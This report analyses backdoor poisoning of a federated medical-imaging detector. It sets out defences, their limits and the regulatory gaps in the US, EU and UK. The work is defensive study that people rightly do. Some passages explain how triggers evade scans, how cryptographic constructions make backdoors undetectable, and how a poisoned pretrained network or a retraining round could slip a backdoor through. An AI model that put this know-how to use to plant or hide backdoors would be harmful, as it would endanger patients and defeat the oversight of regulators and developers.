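Other tests examine how the network's internal units respond to images. The network may answer "no pneumothorax" for both a marked X-ray of a collapsed lung and an X-ray of a healthy chest, but for different reasons. Activation clustering collects the units' responses to all the training images with one label and checks whether they form two separate groups. This requires the poisoned images, which only H has. Each hospital could run the test on its own data, but H would be reporting on itself. Images from a hospital that treats both adults and infants might also form two groups, even without poisoning.

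Pruning removes units that stay inactive on clean X-rays, on the assumption that the backdoor relies on units the ordinary diagnosis doesn't need. It fails if the two share units. It can also remove useful units, such as those that recognise the thymus, which may be inactive if the clean X-rays include no infants.

A third test blends a new X-ray with several others and checks whether the model's answer changes. A strong trigger keeps forcing the same answer whatever the other images show. For the pneumothorax detector, the other images should show collapsed lungs, because "no pneumothorax" is the right answer for most X-rays. Blending can obscure a faint trigger. The test also works only on scans that contain the trigger, so the consortium could not use it to find H's mark before release.

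### Training against a reconstructed trigger

*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to give honest hospitals the triggered examples they lack during federated training. Participants search the partly trained model for a small trigger, much as Neural Cleanse does. The server averages their masks and keeps the pixels where the average is at least 0.5. Participants then paste a patch of that shape onto their own images and train the model to give the correct labels anyway. The server also increases the weight of this extra training when its effect begins to fade.

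The main experiments had 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and ten of the 100 were chosen at random for each round. The malicious participants poisoned half their data with a 5-by-5-pixel trigger. Training lasted 200 rounds, and the defence began at round 100. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the last 20 rounds, for CIFAR-10 photographs divided unevenly among participants. The LP attack concentrates on the layers most important to the backdoor. FLIP is an earlier defence that also trains against reconstructed triggers.

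| Attack | Plain averaging | FLAME | FLIP | FedBAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 97.88% | 93.39% | 4.37% | 1.55% |
| LP | 91.29% | 95.61% | 8.60% | 2.26% |
| A3FL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.40% |

FedBAP also kept the attack success rate at or below 5.89% in every round of these tests. Under the patch attack, accuracy on clean images rose from 85.77% with plain averaging to 89.98% with FedBAP. Yan and colleagues credit the defence with teaching the model more robust features. But in each round, FedBAP's participants also made ten passes over the patched images in addition to the usual two over ordinary ones, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

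Most of the protection came from adjusting the strength of the extra training. Without that adjustment, the patch attack succeeded 97.28% of the time. Replacing the computed pattern with a random one raised the success rate only from 1.55% to 2.25%, so the exact pattern mattered little.

FedBAP kept attack success rates below 6% even when 40% of participants were malicious, but Yan and colleagues used a stronger setting against the LP attack and an even stronger one against A3FL. With weaker settings, the A3FL backdoor tended to return. A consortium would have to choose the setting without knowing which attack it faced.

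The server needs only averages of the masks and updates, so secure aggregation could still be used. Averaging is less suitable for a trigger whose position varies. If each hospital's search found a pacemaker in a different place, the average mask could be below 0.5 everywhere, leaving no patch to train against. Yan and colleagues tested FedBAP on photographs and small images of clothing, but not on medical images.

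### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that there are backdoors no efficient test can detect, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A test is "efficient" here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature checker to a finished network. The checker treats some of the input's fine detail as a possible signature for the rest, and changes the network's answer if the signature is valid. Someone without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered networks differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute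 but hard to reverse) exist, a basic assumption of modern cryptography. It covers only tests that query the model, so someone who inspected the parameters might notice the checker.

The second construction withstands inspection of the parameters and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker follows the prescribed training method and uses the prescribed data, but draws those random numbers from a rigged source. Adding a secret pattern to any input then reverses the network's answer. A tester could tell the rigged numbers from genuine ones only by solving problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that are thought to be infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another shallow network, based on a different hard problem.

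Both constructions give the attacker more control than H has. In the first, the attacker changes the finished network. In the second, the attacker chooses the network's random starting numbers, a job that belongs to the coordinator in a federation. The hospitals could generate those numbers jointly so no single party could rig them.

The theorem about full inspection also doesn't cover the deep networks that read X-rays. It doesn't show that the backdoor would survive further training, or that ordinary data poisoning can plant an undetectable one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that it can't, because existing statistical tests can pick up traces of poisoned data.

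### What false labels can hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that when an attacker acts only through the labels of poisoned training data, a defender with the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn to recognise any trigger the attacker can teach the model. For the backdoor to work, training must teach the model to distinguish inputs with the trigger from inputs without it, and the defender can run the same training to learn the same rule.

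Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One secret rule depended on whether the number in a particular position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. On new lists, both sides' models were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although the attacker's had partly memorised their training examples.

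The consortium can't apply this result directly because only H has marked X-rays, but scanning the model can sometimes supply substitutes. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger was a set of text strings that all had to appear together. When the set had one or two strings, examples found with an existing scanner were as useful as true ones, but with ten strings most attempts failed.

The proof also doesn't cover an intruder who edits H's update directly or computes poisoned images to suit a secret trigger, because both attacks can put information into the model other than through the labels.

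### Certificates from clipping and noise

Certified robustness methods prove that an attack within stated limits could not have changed a particular answer, rather than searching for a backdoor. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents such a method for federated learning. After each round, the server scales the shared model's parameters down if their overall length exceeds a limit, then adds random noise. At the end, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model and takes their majority answer for each test image. If an attack has moved the parameters only slightly, the noisy copies of the attacked and unattacked models overlap so much that the majority answer must be the same.

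CRFL measures an attack by how far each poisoned example is from the original. For one attacker, the largest change it can certify is

r = (σ / (L·a)) · √( −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) / (2P) )

- σ is the amount of noise added in the round of the attack.
- L limits how much a change to a training example can alter a training step.
- a is the attacker's weight multiplied by its scaling factor, number of local training steps, learning rate and share of poisoned examples.
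- p_A is a lower estimate of the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer, and p_B is an upper estimate for the runner-up.
- P is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks with each honest round after the attack.

More noise increases r but lowers the model's accuracy. A clearer majority also increases r, which would be about 2.3 times as large if the winner's share rose from 70% to 99% and the runner-up's fell from 10% to 1%. If H either made its update 20 times as large or poisoned all of its images instead of 5%, r would fall to a twentieth of its value.

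The size of a change is a poor guide to a trigger's visibility. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing a 4 by 4 pixel patch by 0.5 gives a distance of 2. Changing every pixel of a 256 by 256 image by 0.01 gives 2.56, so the faint pattern is the larger attack by CRFL's measure.

The proof makes assumptions that don't fit H. It assumes that all the attackers poison a single round and then train honestly, whereas H attacks in every round. Xie and colleagues say that the analysis could extend to repeated attacks. The proof also requires a convex loss, which means that training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Logistic regression, the simple classifier they tested on handwritten characters and loan records, has a convex loss, but neural networks don't. The value of L in their experiments accounts for changes to the inputs but not to the labels, and H changes both.

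Such a certificate also depends on how much the attacker changed its data, which the consortium can't check. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *FLCert* that a single malicious participant can break CRFL's guarantee because it can change its data as much as it likes.

### A vote among five models

FLCert limits how many models an attacker can influence, whatever the attacker does to its data or updates. The coordinator divides the participants into separate groups, and each group trains its own model. Every model then classifies each new image, and a majority vote determines the result.

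In the example federation, the coordinator could form five groups of four hospitals, train one model per group, and take the majority vote. Hospital H belongs to one group, so it can corrupt only one model. If four models detect a collapsed lung and one does not, H cannot have decided the result, because changing any one vote would still leave at least three votes for a collapsed lung. If the vote is 3–2, H's group could have supplied the deciding vote.

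A corrupted model can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two, so the result is safe if the lead is more than twice the number of corrupted models. A 4–1 vote has a lead of three and is safe against one corrupted model, while a 5–0 vote is safe against two. Cao and colleagues proved that no stronger guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the groups train.

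Suppose all five models find the disease in 700 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs in the test set, four find it in 130, and three find it in 50. The vote has a sensitivity of 88%, and 83% of the cases are guaranteed because at least four models find the disease in them. If the mark itself doesn't confuse the other four models, H could put it on all 1,000 X-rays and make the vote miss at most 50 more cases. The single backdoored detector in the original example missed 950.

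The guarantee holds for any kind of trigger, including the pacemaker, which Neural Cleanse would miss. The other four groups have about 320 correctly labelled X-rays of collapsed lungs in patients with pacemakers, and H's false labels never reach their models.

However, each model learns from 20,000 images instead of 100,000, which usually makes it less accurate, though voting can recover some of the lost accuracy. H also has more influence on its own group's model, with a weight of 25% instead of 5%. In the toy model of dilution with 5% forgetting, the backdoor in the group's model would settle at a strength of 0.87 instead of 0.51. The next table shows how the trade-off changes with the number of groups.

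| Groups | Images per model | H's weight in its group | Narrowest guaranteed vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,000–35,000 | 14–17% | 3–0 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 25% | 4–1 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 50% | 7–3 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100% | 12–8 |

With 20 groups, the hospitals no longer train together. With ten, each hospital can calculate its partner's update from its own and the group's average, so secure aggregation doesn't hide partners' updates from each other.

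FLCert can also use overlapping groups. There are 4,845 ways to choose four hospitals from 20, and H is in a fifth of those groups. If the consortium trained a model for every group, any answer with more than 70% of the votes would be safe, whereas five groups require 80%. Training models for a random sample of the groups would take less computation, but the guarantee would then have a small chance of being wrong.

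Training five separate groups need not take more computation than training one federation, because each hospital still trains only one model. Reading a scan takes five times as much computation. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 participants trained 500 models on handwritten digits. For 81% of test images, the models' vote was correct and guaranteed to stay correct under any attack by 100 malicious participants. This result is weak evidence of how five hospital groups would perform, because the digits were evenly distributed and a collapsed lung is harder to recognise than a digit.

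### What the vote does not guarantee

The proof guarantees that H did not change the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. If all five models were poor at detecting small lung collapses, they could miss one by a vote of 5–0, and the guarantee would still hold.

Children could be worse off because the children's hospital belongs to only one group, so the other four models may have been trained on few or no X-rays of infants. Those models could outvote the only one that had learned to recognize an infant's thymus. Preventing this would require children's X-rays in several groups.

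A second malicious hospital would corrupt another model only if it were in a different group, and then only 5–0 votes would be guaranteed. The coordinator should therefore fix the groups before training, using identities that hospitals can't change. For this reason, Cao and colleagues assign participants to groups by a hash of their user IDs.

The vote also does not protect against evasion. DOPA's computed trigger fooled an unpoisoned model about half the time, and such a trigger could fool several groups' models at once.

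H must also have no influence on the other four groups. The proof would no longer hold if the coordinator used a test score reported by H to decide when to stop all training, or fine-tuned all five models on images that included some from H. Combining the five models into one network after training would also break the guarantee, because H's model would again affect every answer.

The most serious gap is a poisoned starting model. Hospitals often begin with a network that someone else has trained on other images. If all five groups start from the same backdoored network and the backdoor survives their training, all five models may give the attacker's answer. Scanning the network before training might not find the backdoor, because the supplier controlled the network's entire training, as the attacker does in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. Using a different supplier's network for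 each group would reduce the risk, provided those networks did not share an earlier source. The groups could avoid the risk by starting from random parameters, but each model would then have to learn everything from 20,000 X-rays.

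## What assurance clinical use requires

Before doctors can use the detector on patients, its manufacturer usually needs a regulator's permission or a certificate from an approved inspection body. US guidance and EU law name data poisoning as a threat to such software. Neither prescribes a test for backdoors or calls for a consortium to state how many compromised hospitals its model can tolerate.

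### Binding law in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates image-based diagnostic software as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most went through the 510(k) pathway for moderate-risk devices, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance to one already on the market. A backdoored detector could pass this comparison because it performs normally on unmarked X-rays.

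The binding law on cybersecurity is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022. It applies to a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features an attacker could exploit. A detector on a networked hospital server would normally qualify. The sponsor, the party applying to the FDA, must have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. It must also plan for handling weaknesses found after release and supply a list of the device's software components. MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, notes that breaking these rules is a prohibited act under the same statute.

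The wording of Section 524B is broad enough to include a backdoor, although it does not mention poisoning. The section also does not define "related systems", so it is unclear whether the training computer at hospital H counts as one. The list of components would not help much, because it covers software libraries and not the hospitals whose data was used to train the model.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains how the agency expects manufacturers to meet these duties. The guidance is final but not binding. It replaced a June 2025 version, mainly to match new quality rules that incorporate ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the guidance mandates no specific technical measures. It recommends threat modelling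 (working out who might attack the device and how), access controls, and security testing.

### The FDA's draft on AI devices

FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), published on 7 January, addresses poisoning directly. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finishing it as only a second-tier priority. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027. No final version had appeared by late November 2026, and even a final version would only make recommendations.

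H's attack fits two separate descriptions in the draft. One is data poisoning, the deliberate injection of "inauthentic or maliciously modified data". The other, under the heading of model bias, is a backdoor that an attacker could embed during training to trigger biased behaviour later.

Sponsors should also describe how they trained the model, and the FDA gives federated learning as one example. If they started from a pre-trained network, they should explain where they got it and what data its developers used. A reviewer could therefore learn that 20 hospitals had contributed to the detector, and could ask whether the starting model had been poisoned. A poisoned starting model would defeat the voting defence.

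The draft's minimum security tests would not find H's backdoor. Fuzz testers feed the software malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves, but a marked X-ray is a valid file. Penetration testers try to break into the system, so they might discover that an outsider could reach the image archive, but they would not normally look for a rule the network had already learned.

The FDA recommends hashes and anomaly detection against poisoning. Hashes would still match if H poisoned its files before hashing them, and anomaly detection could flag the children's hospital before H. The FDA suggests secure multi-party computation and differential privacy against forged training data. Secure multi-party computation can hide the updates a coordinator needs to inspect, and differential privacy would offer little protection among only 20 hospitals. The FDA also suggests watermarking, which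 helps to prove who owns a model but has no obvious bearing on whether a member has poisoned it.

The draft's advice on ordinary performance testing may be more useful. The agency wants results broken down by factors that generally include age, sex, race, clinical site and scanner equipment. Measuring sensitivity by age and site could reveal that the model had become worse for children. Pacemakers are not on the list, but sponsors should add other factors that could affect the device. If the consortium added pacemakers, the results would expose a backdoor that they trigger.

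For software that helps doctors interpret images, the FDA usually relies on reader studies, which compare doctors' performance with and without the software. These studies could measure how many triggered cases radiologists still catch after the detector misses them, but only if some of the scans carried the trigger.

### AAMI CR515 and reviewers' questions

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a standards body, covers machine-learning threats in more detail in its report CR515:2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the report lists 15 types of threat, with guidance on assessing and reducing each one. They include backdoors introduced by manipulating training data or model parameters, and compromised components from outside suppliers.

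CR515 is voluntary, but the FDA has recognised it, so a sponsor can cite it when explaining its security work. It supplements SW96, the association's standard for managing security risks, by linking machine-learning threats to possible harm to patients.

FDA reviewers already seem to ask about these threats. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports a "dramatic increase" in the agency's questions about AI security, including data poisoning. Some of the questions concern products with only a USB port and no internet connection. The firm gives no count and sells advice on FDA applications, so its report is an impression from practice. Still, it suggests that sponsors cannot safely ignore the draft just because it is not binding.

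Answering a question about poisoning is much less demanding than testing for it. The consortium could answer by describing its access controls and hashes, both of which the FDA suggests, without measuring whether either would stop H.

### Retraining under an approved plan

The hospitals will want to retrain the detector as they collect new X-rays. The FDA normally requires a new submission for significant changes to a device, which is slow for software that its makers expect to update repeatedly. In 2022, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, in which the sponsor describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application. According to the Congressional Research Service, the sponsor can then make those changes without another submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

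The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software in August 2025. The guidance covers what a plan should contain and which changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Like the cybersecurity guidance, it is not binding.

A detector poisoned during retraining could be released under such a plan. Suppose the FDA clears the detector while all 20 hospitals are honest. The plan lets the consortium release a retrained version each year if it finds at least 88% of the 1,000 collapsed lungs in the test set. An intruder then takes over H's training computer and adds the 250 poisoned X-rays. The retrained detector finds 900, or 90%, so the consortium sends it to every hospital without another FDA review.

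The pacemaker backdoor would reduce overall sensitivity to 86.6%, so the model would fail this plan but pass one with a limit of 85%. A separate limit for patients with pacemakers would easily catch the backdoor in either case.

Yearly retraining can also build up a backdoor. Suppose each update takes ten rounds and starts from the version already in use. In the toy model of dilution, with 5% forgetting per round, the backdoor's strength is 0.33 after the first update and approaches 0.51 after the fifth. The backdoor does not fade between updates, because the hospitals do no training then. If the consortium compares each version only with the previous one, the later changes will look small even on scans that carry the trigger. The consortium should also compare each version with the one the FDA originally cleared.

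The law does not exempt a backdoored update from a new submission, because the detector is no longer safe, but the consortium would not know it was unsafe. A new submission might not reveal the backdoor either, since the reviewer would see the same 90% sensitivity. The reviewer might at least ask who had joined the consortium, or why the share of H's images labelled as collapsed lungs had fallen by half.

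The consortium could address those questions in the plan. For example, it could require an independent check of each hospital's labels before retraining and a new submission whenever a hospital joins.

### European rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack. These include what the Act calls data poisoning (manipulation of the training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components).

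H's false labels are clearly data poisoning under this definition, and a backdoored starting network is model poisoning. An update that an intruder edits by hand is harder to classify. Researchers call it model poisoning, but it changes neither the training data nor a pre-trained component. The article also covers attacks on "model flaws", so a regulator could probably apply it to such an update.

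The article imposes a general duty of resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That covers an intruder at H, but it may not cover a malicious hospital, which is an authorised member of the consortium. The more specific wording on data poisoning does not distinguish between insiders and outsiders, which should make this loophole difficult to use.

The AI Act generally treats medical software as high-risk if the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities designate to certify devices. Software that informs diagnosis usually needs this assessment. The AI Act was originally designed so that the notified body would check the requirements of both laws together.

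The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

The detector's manufacturer will have to comply directly with Article 15 and the Act's other high-risk requirements from August 2028 if medical devices remain in Section A of the Act's list of product laws, where the original Act placed them. For products in Section B, those requirements have to come through the product's own legislation. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a wider revision of the device rules. If the move is adopted, protection against poisoning will depend on what the EU writes into those rules.

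The MDR, which already applies, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, but does not mention poisoning. A notified body could ask about poisoning under that general duty, just as an FDA reviewer could under section 524B.

The AI Act has an equivalent of the American change control plan. When a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and that the original assessment covered do not require a new assessment. A European plan would therefore need the same safeguards against a poisoned retraining round.

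In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives and do not mention poisoning. Jones Day (2026) reports that the government's Life Sciences Sector Plan of July 2026 promises a reformed device framework and an "International Reliance Framework", under which Britain would use foreign regulators' approvals. If the MHRA accepted an FDA clearance for the detector, it is possible that neither regulator would have examined it for a backdoor.

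### Who is responsible for the model

Under the MDR, the manufacturer is the person or organisation that makes a device, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. A consortium that exists only as a set of contracts is not a legal person, so it would have to set up a company or name the coordinator or one of the hospitals as the manufacturer. It faces the same choice in the United States, where the duties in section 524B fall on the sponsor. If it chose H, the attacker would run the safety tests and answer the regulator's questions.

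The MDR lets health institutions make devices for their own use under lighter rules. This exemption is a poor fit for the detector because it does not allow an institution to transfer the device to another legal entity, and the coordinator sends the model to 20 hospitals.

ISO 13485 gives the manufacturer a way to impose conditions on the members. A manufacturer that outsources work affecting the quality of the device must control that work in proportion to the risk and have a written quality agreement. Training at H looks like outsourced work, and the agreement could give the manufacturer a right to check labels and inspect the training computer. However, the FDA's AI draft says the agency generally does not assess compliance with quality rules when it reviews a 510(k) application, so a reviewer may never read the agreement.

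The manufacturer can know which hospital sent an update, how many images the hospital claims to have used, and whether the hospital's files still match earlier hashes. It cannot tell whether the labels are correct unless someone with access to the data compares them with the scans. If the consortium uses secure aggregation, the manufacturer also cannot examine H's individual update. It will therefore have to rely on H for much of what it tells a regulator about H's data.

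The manufacturer's ignorance of the backdoor may not protect it in court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured patient when a third party, such as the compromised hospital, also contributed to the harm. The manufacturer may be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this defence would be weak if a radiologist could have found the false labels by re-reading a few dozen X-rays.

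### No required backdoor test

The table gives the status of the main texts in December 2026.

| Text | Status | Relevance to poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | US law, in force | Requires reasonable assurance of cybersecurity; does not name poisoning |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | Recommends threat modelling and security testing |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft, not binding | Names poisoning and backdoors; sets fuzz and penetration testing as the minimum |
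| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final, not binding | Covers how sponsors test planned updates |
| AAMI CR515:2025 | Voluntary, recognised by the FDA | Lists poisoning and backdoors among its threats |
| AI Act, Article 15 | EU law; duties for AI in regulated products start in August 2028 | Requires measures against poisoning "where appropriate" |
| MDR | EU law, in force | Requires information security; does not name poisoning |
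| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | UK law, in force; reform planned | Does not name poisoning |

None of the laws requires a backdoor test, and the guidance and voluntary standards cannot require one. The laws also don't specify how well a model must perform if a contributing hospital is compromised. Such a requirement might be that the detector must find at least 80% of collapsed lungs even if one of the 20 hospitals is malicious.

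A reviewer could still ask for a backdoor test. In its draft, the FDA wants sponsors to assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", where the risk justifies it. The same draft includes a warning about backdoors, so a reviewer could call a trigger foreseeable. The sponsor could reply that the phrase refers to new scanners and different patients, which is how most engineers would probably read it.

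### An assurance case for the detector

Without an official tolerance, the consortium could state its own and defend it in an assurance case, which sets out each safety claim with the evidence for it. Suppose the hospitals use the detector to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. They train five models, each in a separate group of four hospitals, and take a majority vote, as in the earlier example. Their overall claim is that one compromised hospital cannot reduce sensitivity on the test set below 83%.

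| Claim | Evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| **Members:** at most one hospital is compromised | Admission checks, digital certificates, security audits | That no second hospital is compromised |
| **Data:** no hospital used many false labels | Hashes, independent re-reading of a random sample, comparison with radiology reports | That a small number of false labels, or a trigger with plausible labels, would come to light |
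| **Training:** one hospital can corrupt only one of the five models | Groups fixed in advance, separate training, starting networks from different suppliers | That the starting networks are clean |
| **Finished model:** no known feature or tested mark hides collapsed lungs | Sensitivity by site, age and implanted device; trigger searches; tests with added marks | That no untested trigger works |
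| **Monitoring:** the hospitals would notice a pattern of missed cases and could restore an earlier version | Comparison of the detector's answers with final diagnoses, saved versions, a rehearsed withdrawal | That a rare trigger would cause enough misses to form a pattern |

The data audit and the performance tests can each catch some attacks that the other might miss. The audit would probably miss the pacemaker attack, which the performance tests would expose. An invented mark is easier to catch by auditing the labels, which would be false, than by using the test set. A faint trigger with plausible labels could pass both checks, leaving the vote as the main protection.

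The vote depends on a claim about how many members are compromised, which is hard to support with evidence. If each of 20 hospitals had a 1% chance of being compromised during training, and the attacks were independent, the chance of two or more compromised hospitals would be 1.7%. If the chance per hospital were 5%, it would be 26%. No reliable estimate exists for real hospitals, and their risks are not independent. Several members may use the same image-archive software, so a single weakness could expose them all.

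Two compromised hospitals would be in different groups about 84% of the time. Only unanimous votes would then be safe, and the guaranteed sensitivity in the example would fall from 83% to 70%.

Even the 83% figure applies only to X-rays like those in the test set, and it does not cover evasion.

### Whether adversarial testing should be mandatory

One argument for mandatory testing is that consortia otherwise have an incentive not to search for backdoors. A consortium that skips the search avoids its cost and a possible product delay, and can still truthfully report that it has found no backdoors. A legal requirement would remove this advantage. The FDA could recommend a backdoor test alongside the minimum security tests already listed in its draft guidance, but a binding requirement would need a firmer legal basis than guidance.

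Available methods for scanning a finished model can miss the trigger, so a stronger test would also examine the training process. A test team would play the attacker at one hospital in a copy of the federation, plant a known backdoor, and delete the model afterwards. Because the testers would know what they had planted, they could determine whether the safeguards detected the attack and measure exactly how often the trigger worked. The consortium would report both results.

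The time needed to test safeguards against planted backdoors is a serious objection to requiring such tests. Trying a patch, a faint pattern and a pacemaker trigger at each of two hospitals would take six training runs, or 12 days at two days per run. Catching all six attacks would still prove little, because safeguards that miss 39% of attacks would catch all six about one time in 20. The consortium would need 59 runs without a miss, which would take 118 days, to show with 95% confidence that the safeguards miss fewer than 5% of such attacks.

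Using smaller models and public X-rays would make the exercise require fewer resources, but the results might not carry over to the real detector. In the BackFed benchmark, the best defence changed with the data.

False alarms would add to the burden. Suppose 10 of 1,000 submitted models have a backdoor, and a scan catches 80% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. It would flag eight backdoored models and about 50 clean ones, so only about 14% of the alarms would be real. Investigating one alarm by retraining with different hospitals left out could take 18 days in the example federation. Patients would wait longer for a useful detector, and a hospital with unusual patients could come under suspicion.

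There is also no agreed test to mandate. Even a widely used scan such as Neural Cleanse does not suit a detector with only two labels. An attacker could practise against a published test until the backdoor passed. A certificate from a weak test might make doctors less careful about the detector's mistakes.

The device industry might also object to more paperwork. McCarty (2025) reports in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two trade associations called the FDA's draft AI guidance partly redundant with existing guidance. That complaint would apply less to a backdoor test, because fuzz and penetration testing do not check for behaviour that a network has learned.

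These objections are stronger against a pass mark than against a duty to test and report. A regulator could require a few tests with planted backdoors and have the sponsor disclose the triggers, attack success rates, false alarms and number of compromised hospitals it claims the system can tolerate. The results would help regulators judge whether a common pass mark is realistic. For a detector with a change control plan, the sponsor should repeat the tests whenever the participating hospitals or training method change, because safeguards that worked for 20 hospitals may not work for 30.

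## Finding and removing a backdoor after deployment

Once doctors use the detector, it misses collapsed lungs in patients whose X-rays carry the trigger, which gives the hospitals another chance to discover the backdoor. But it also misses one in ten other patients with a collapsed lung, and a few dozen extra misses a year are hard to notice among hundreds.

### Forty patients among 8,000

Suppose the 20 hospitals run 400,000 chest X-rays a year through the detector, and 8,000 of them show a pneumothorax. At 90% sensitivity, the detector finds 7,200. If 40 of the 8,000 carry the trigger, the detector misses all 40, including the 36 it would otherwise have found. It then finds 7,164, and sensitivity falls to 89.55%.

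A 90% sensitivity measured on 8,000 cases has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 8,000), or 0.34 percentage points, so the drop of 0.45 points is about 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a drop at least that large in about one year in 11.

Even this assumes that the hospitals eventually verify every diagnosis. If they verify a random quarter, the drop is 0.7 standard errors. The 90% figure is also uncertain, because the consortium estimated it from 1,000 test cases, with a standard error of 0.95 points. With both uncertainties included, a full year's drop is less than half a standard error.

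The table assumes full verification and a known sensitivity of 90%, with 4% of patients having a pacemaker, as in the earlier examples. These results would change if the triggered cases clustered.

| Where the 40 triggered cases occur | Cases examined | Sensitivity | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly, all hospitals combined | 8,000 | 89.55% | 1.3 |
| Spread evenly, one hospital examined | 400 | 89.55% | 0.3 |
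| All at the hospital examined | 400 | 81% | 6.0 |
| All among patients with pacemakers | 320 | 78.75% | 6.7 |

Suppose the consortium investigates when the number of missed collapsed lungs exceeds the expected number by three standard errors. If the cases affected by the backdoor were concentrated at one hospital, the misses would reach that threshold after about three months, when the detector had missed 19 of 100 collapsed lungs there instead of the expected 10. If the cases were spread evenly across the hospitals, reaching it would take five years, and the consortium would probably have retrained the detector several times by then.

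Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. With 100 hospitals and patient groups under review, a threshold of two standard errors would flag about two of them by chance in each review, while a threshold of three would flag about one every seven reviews.

Measuring sensitivity by group works only if the hospitals record the feature that acts as the trigger. It can't detect a mark the attacker invented, because no patient record would list it. An attacker who can alter scans only at hospital H would cause a cluster of missed cases there, but might also control what H reports about them. Radiologists from another hospital should therefore check a sample of H's diagnoses.

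### Estimates of the time to discovery

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a poisoned radiology model would take 6 to 12 months to discover, and a federated one more than a year. In their introduction, they describe delays of 6 to 12 months or longer as "observed", but in a footnote to another of their hypothetical scenarios, they say they modelled that scenario's delay from studies of monitoring after deployment, with "no direct measurement available".

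They suggest three ways a backdoor might be discovered. Researchers studying patient outcomes could notice a disparity, typically 6 to 24 months after deployment. A chance cluster of triggered cases could prompt an investigation, or an insider could disclose the attack. These possibilities are reasonable, but they do not establish how long discovery typically takes. In the example above, the delay ranges from three months to five years, depending only on where the triggered cases occur.

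### Monitoring disagreement between models

A second model can reveal missed findings before anyone has verified the diagnosis. If an independent detector reports a collapsed lung and the consortium's detector doesn't, a radiologist can look at the X-ray the same day.

*Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY* (2025) proposes showing doctors the separate answers of several models instead of merging them, and treating disagreement as a sign of diagnostic uncertainty. Abtahi and colleagues adapt this idea to detect poisoning. For radiology, they recommend comparing the current model with its two previous versions and with models from other vendors. Radiologists would then look for disagreements concentrated in particular groups of patients.

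The independence of the models matters more than their number. If H had already poisoned the two previous versions, all three might miss the same triggered X-rays. A competitor's model is a better comparison, unless it started from the same backdoored network or was trained on the same poisoned data. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that MEDLEY would fail if an attack compromised every model.

The five-model vote described earlier would already supply some of this information. A backdoor from H would make one group's model repeatedly give a different answer from the others on triggered X-rays. The combined answer alone would hide that pattern, so the consortium should keep the individual votes.

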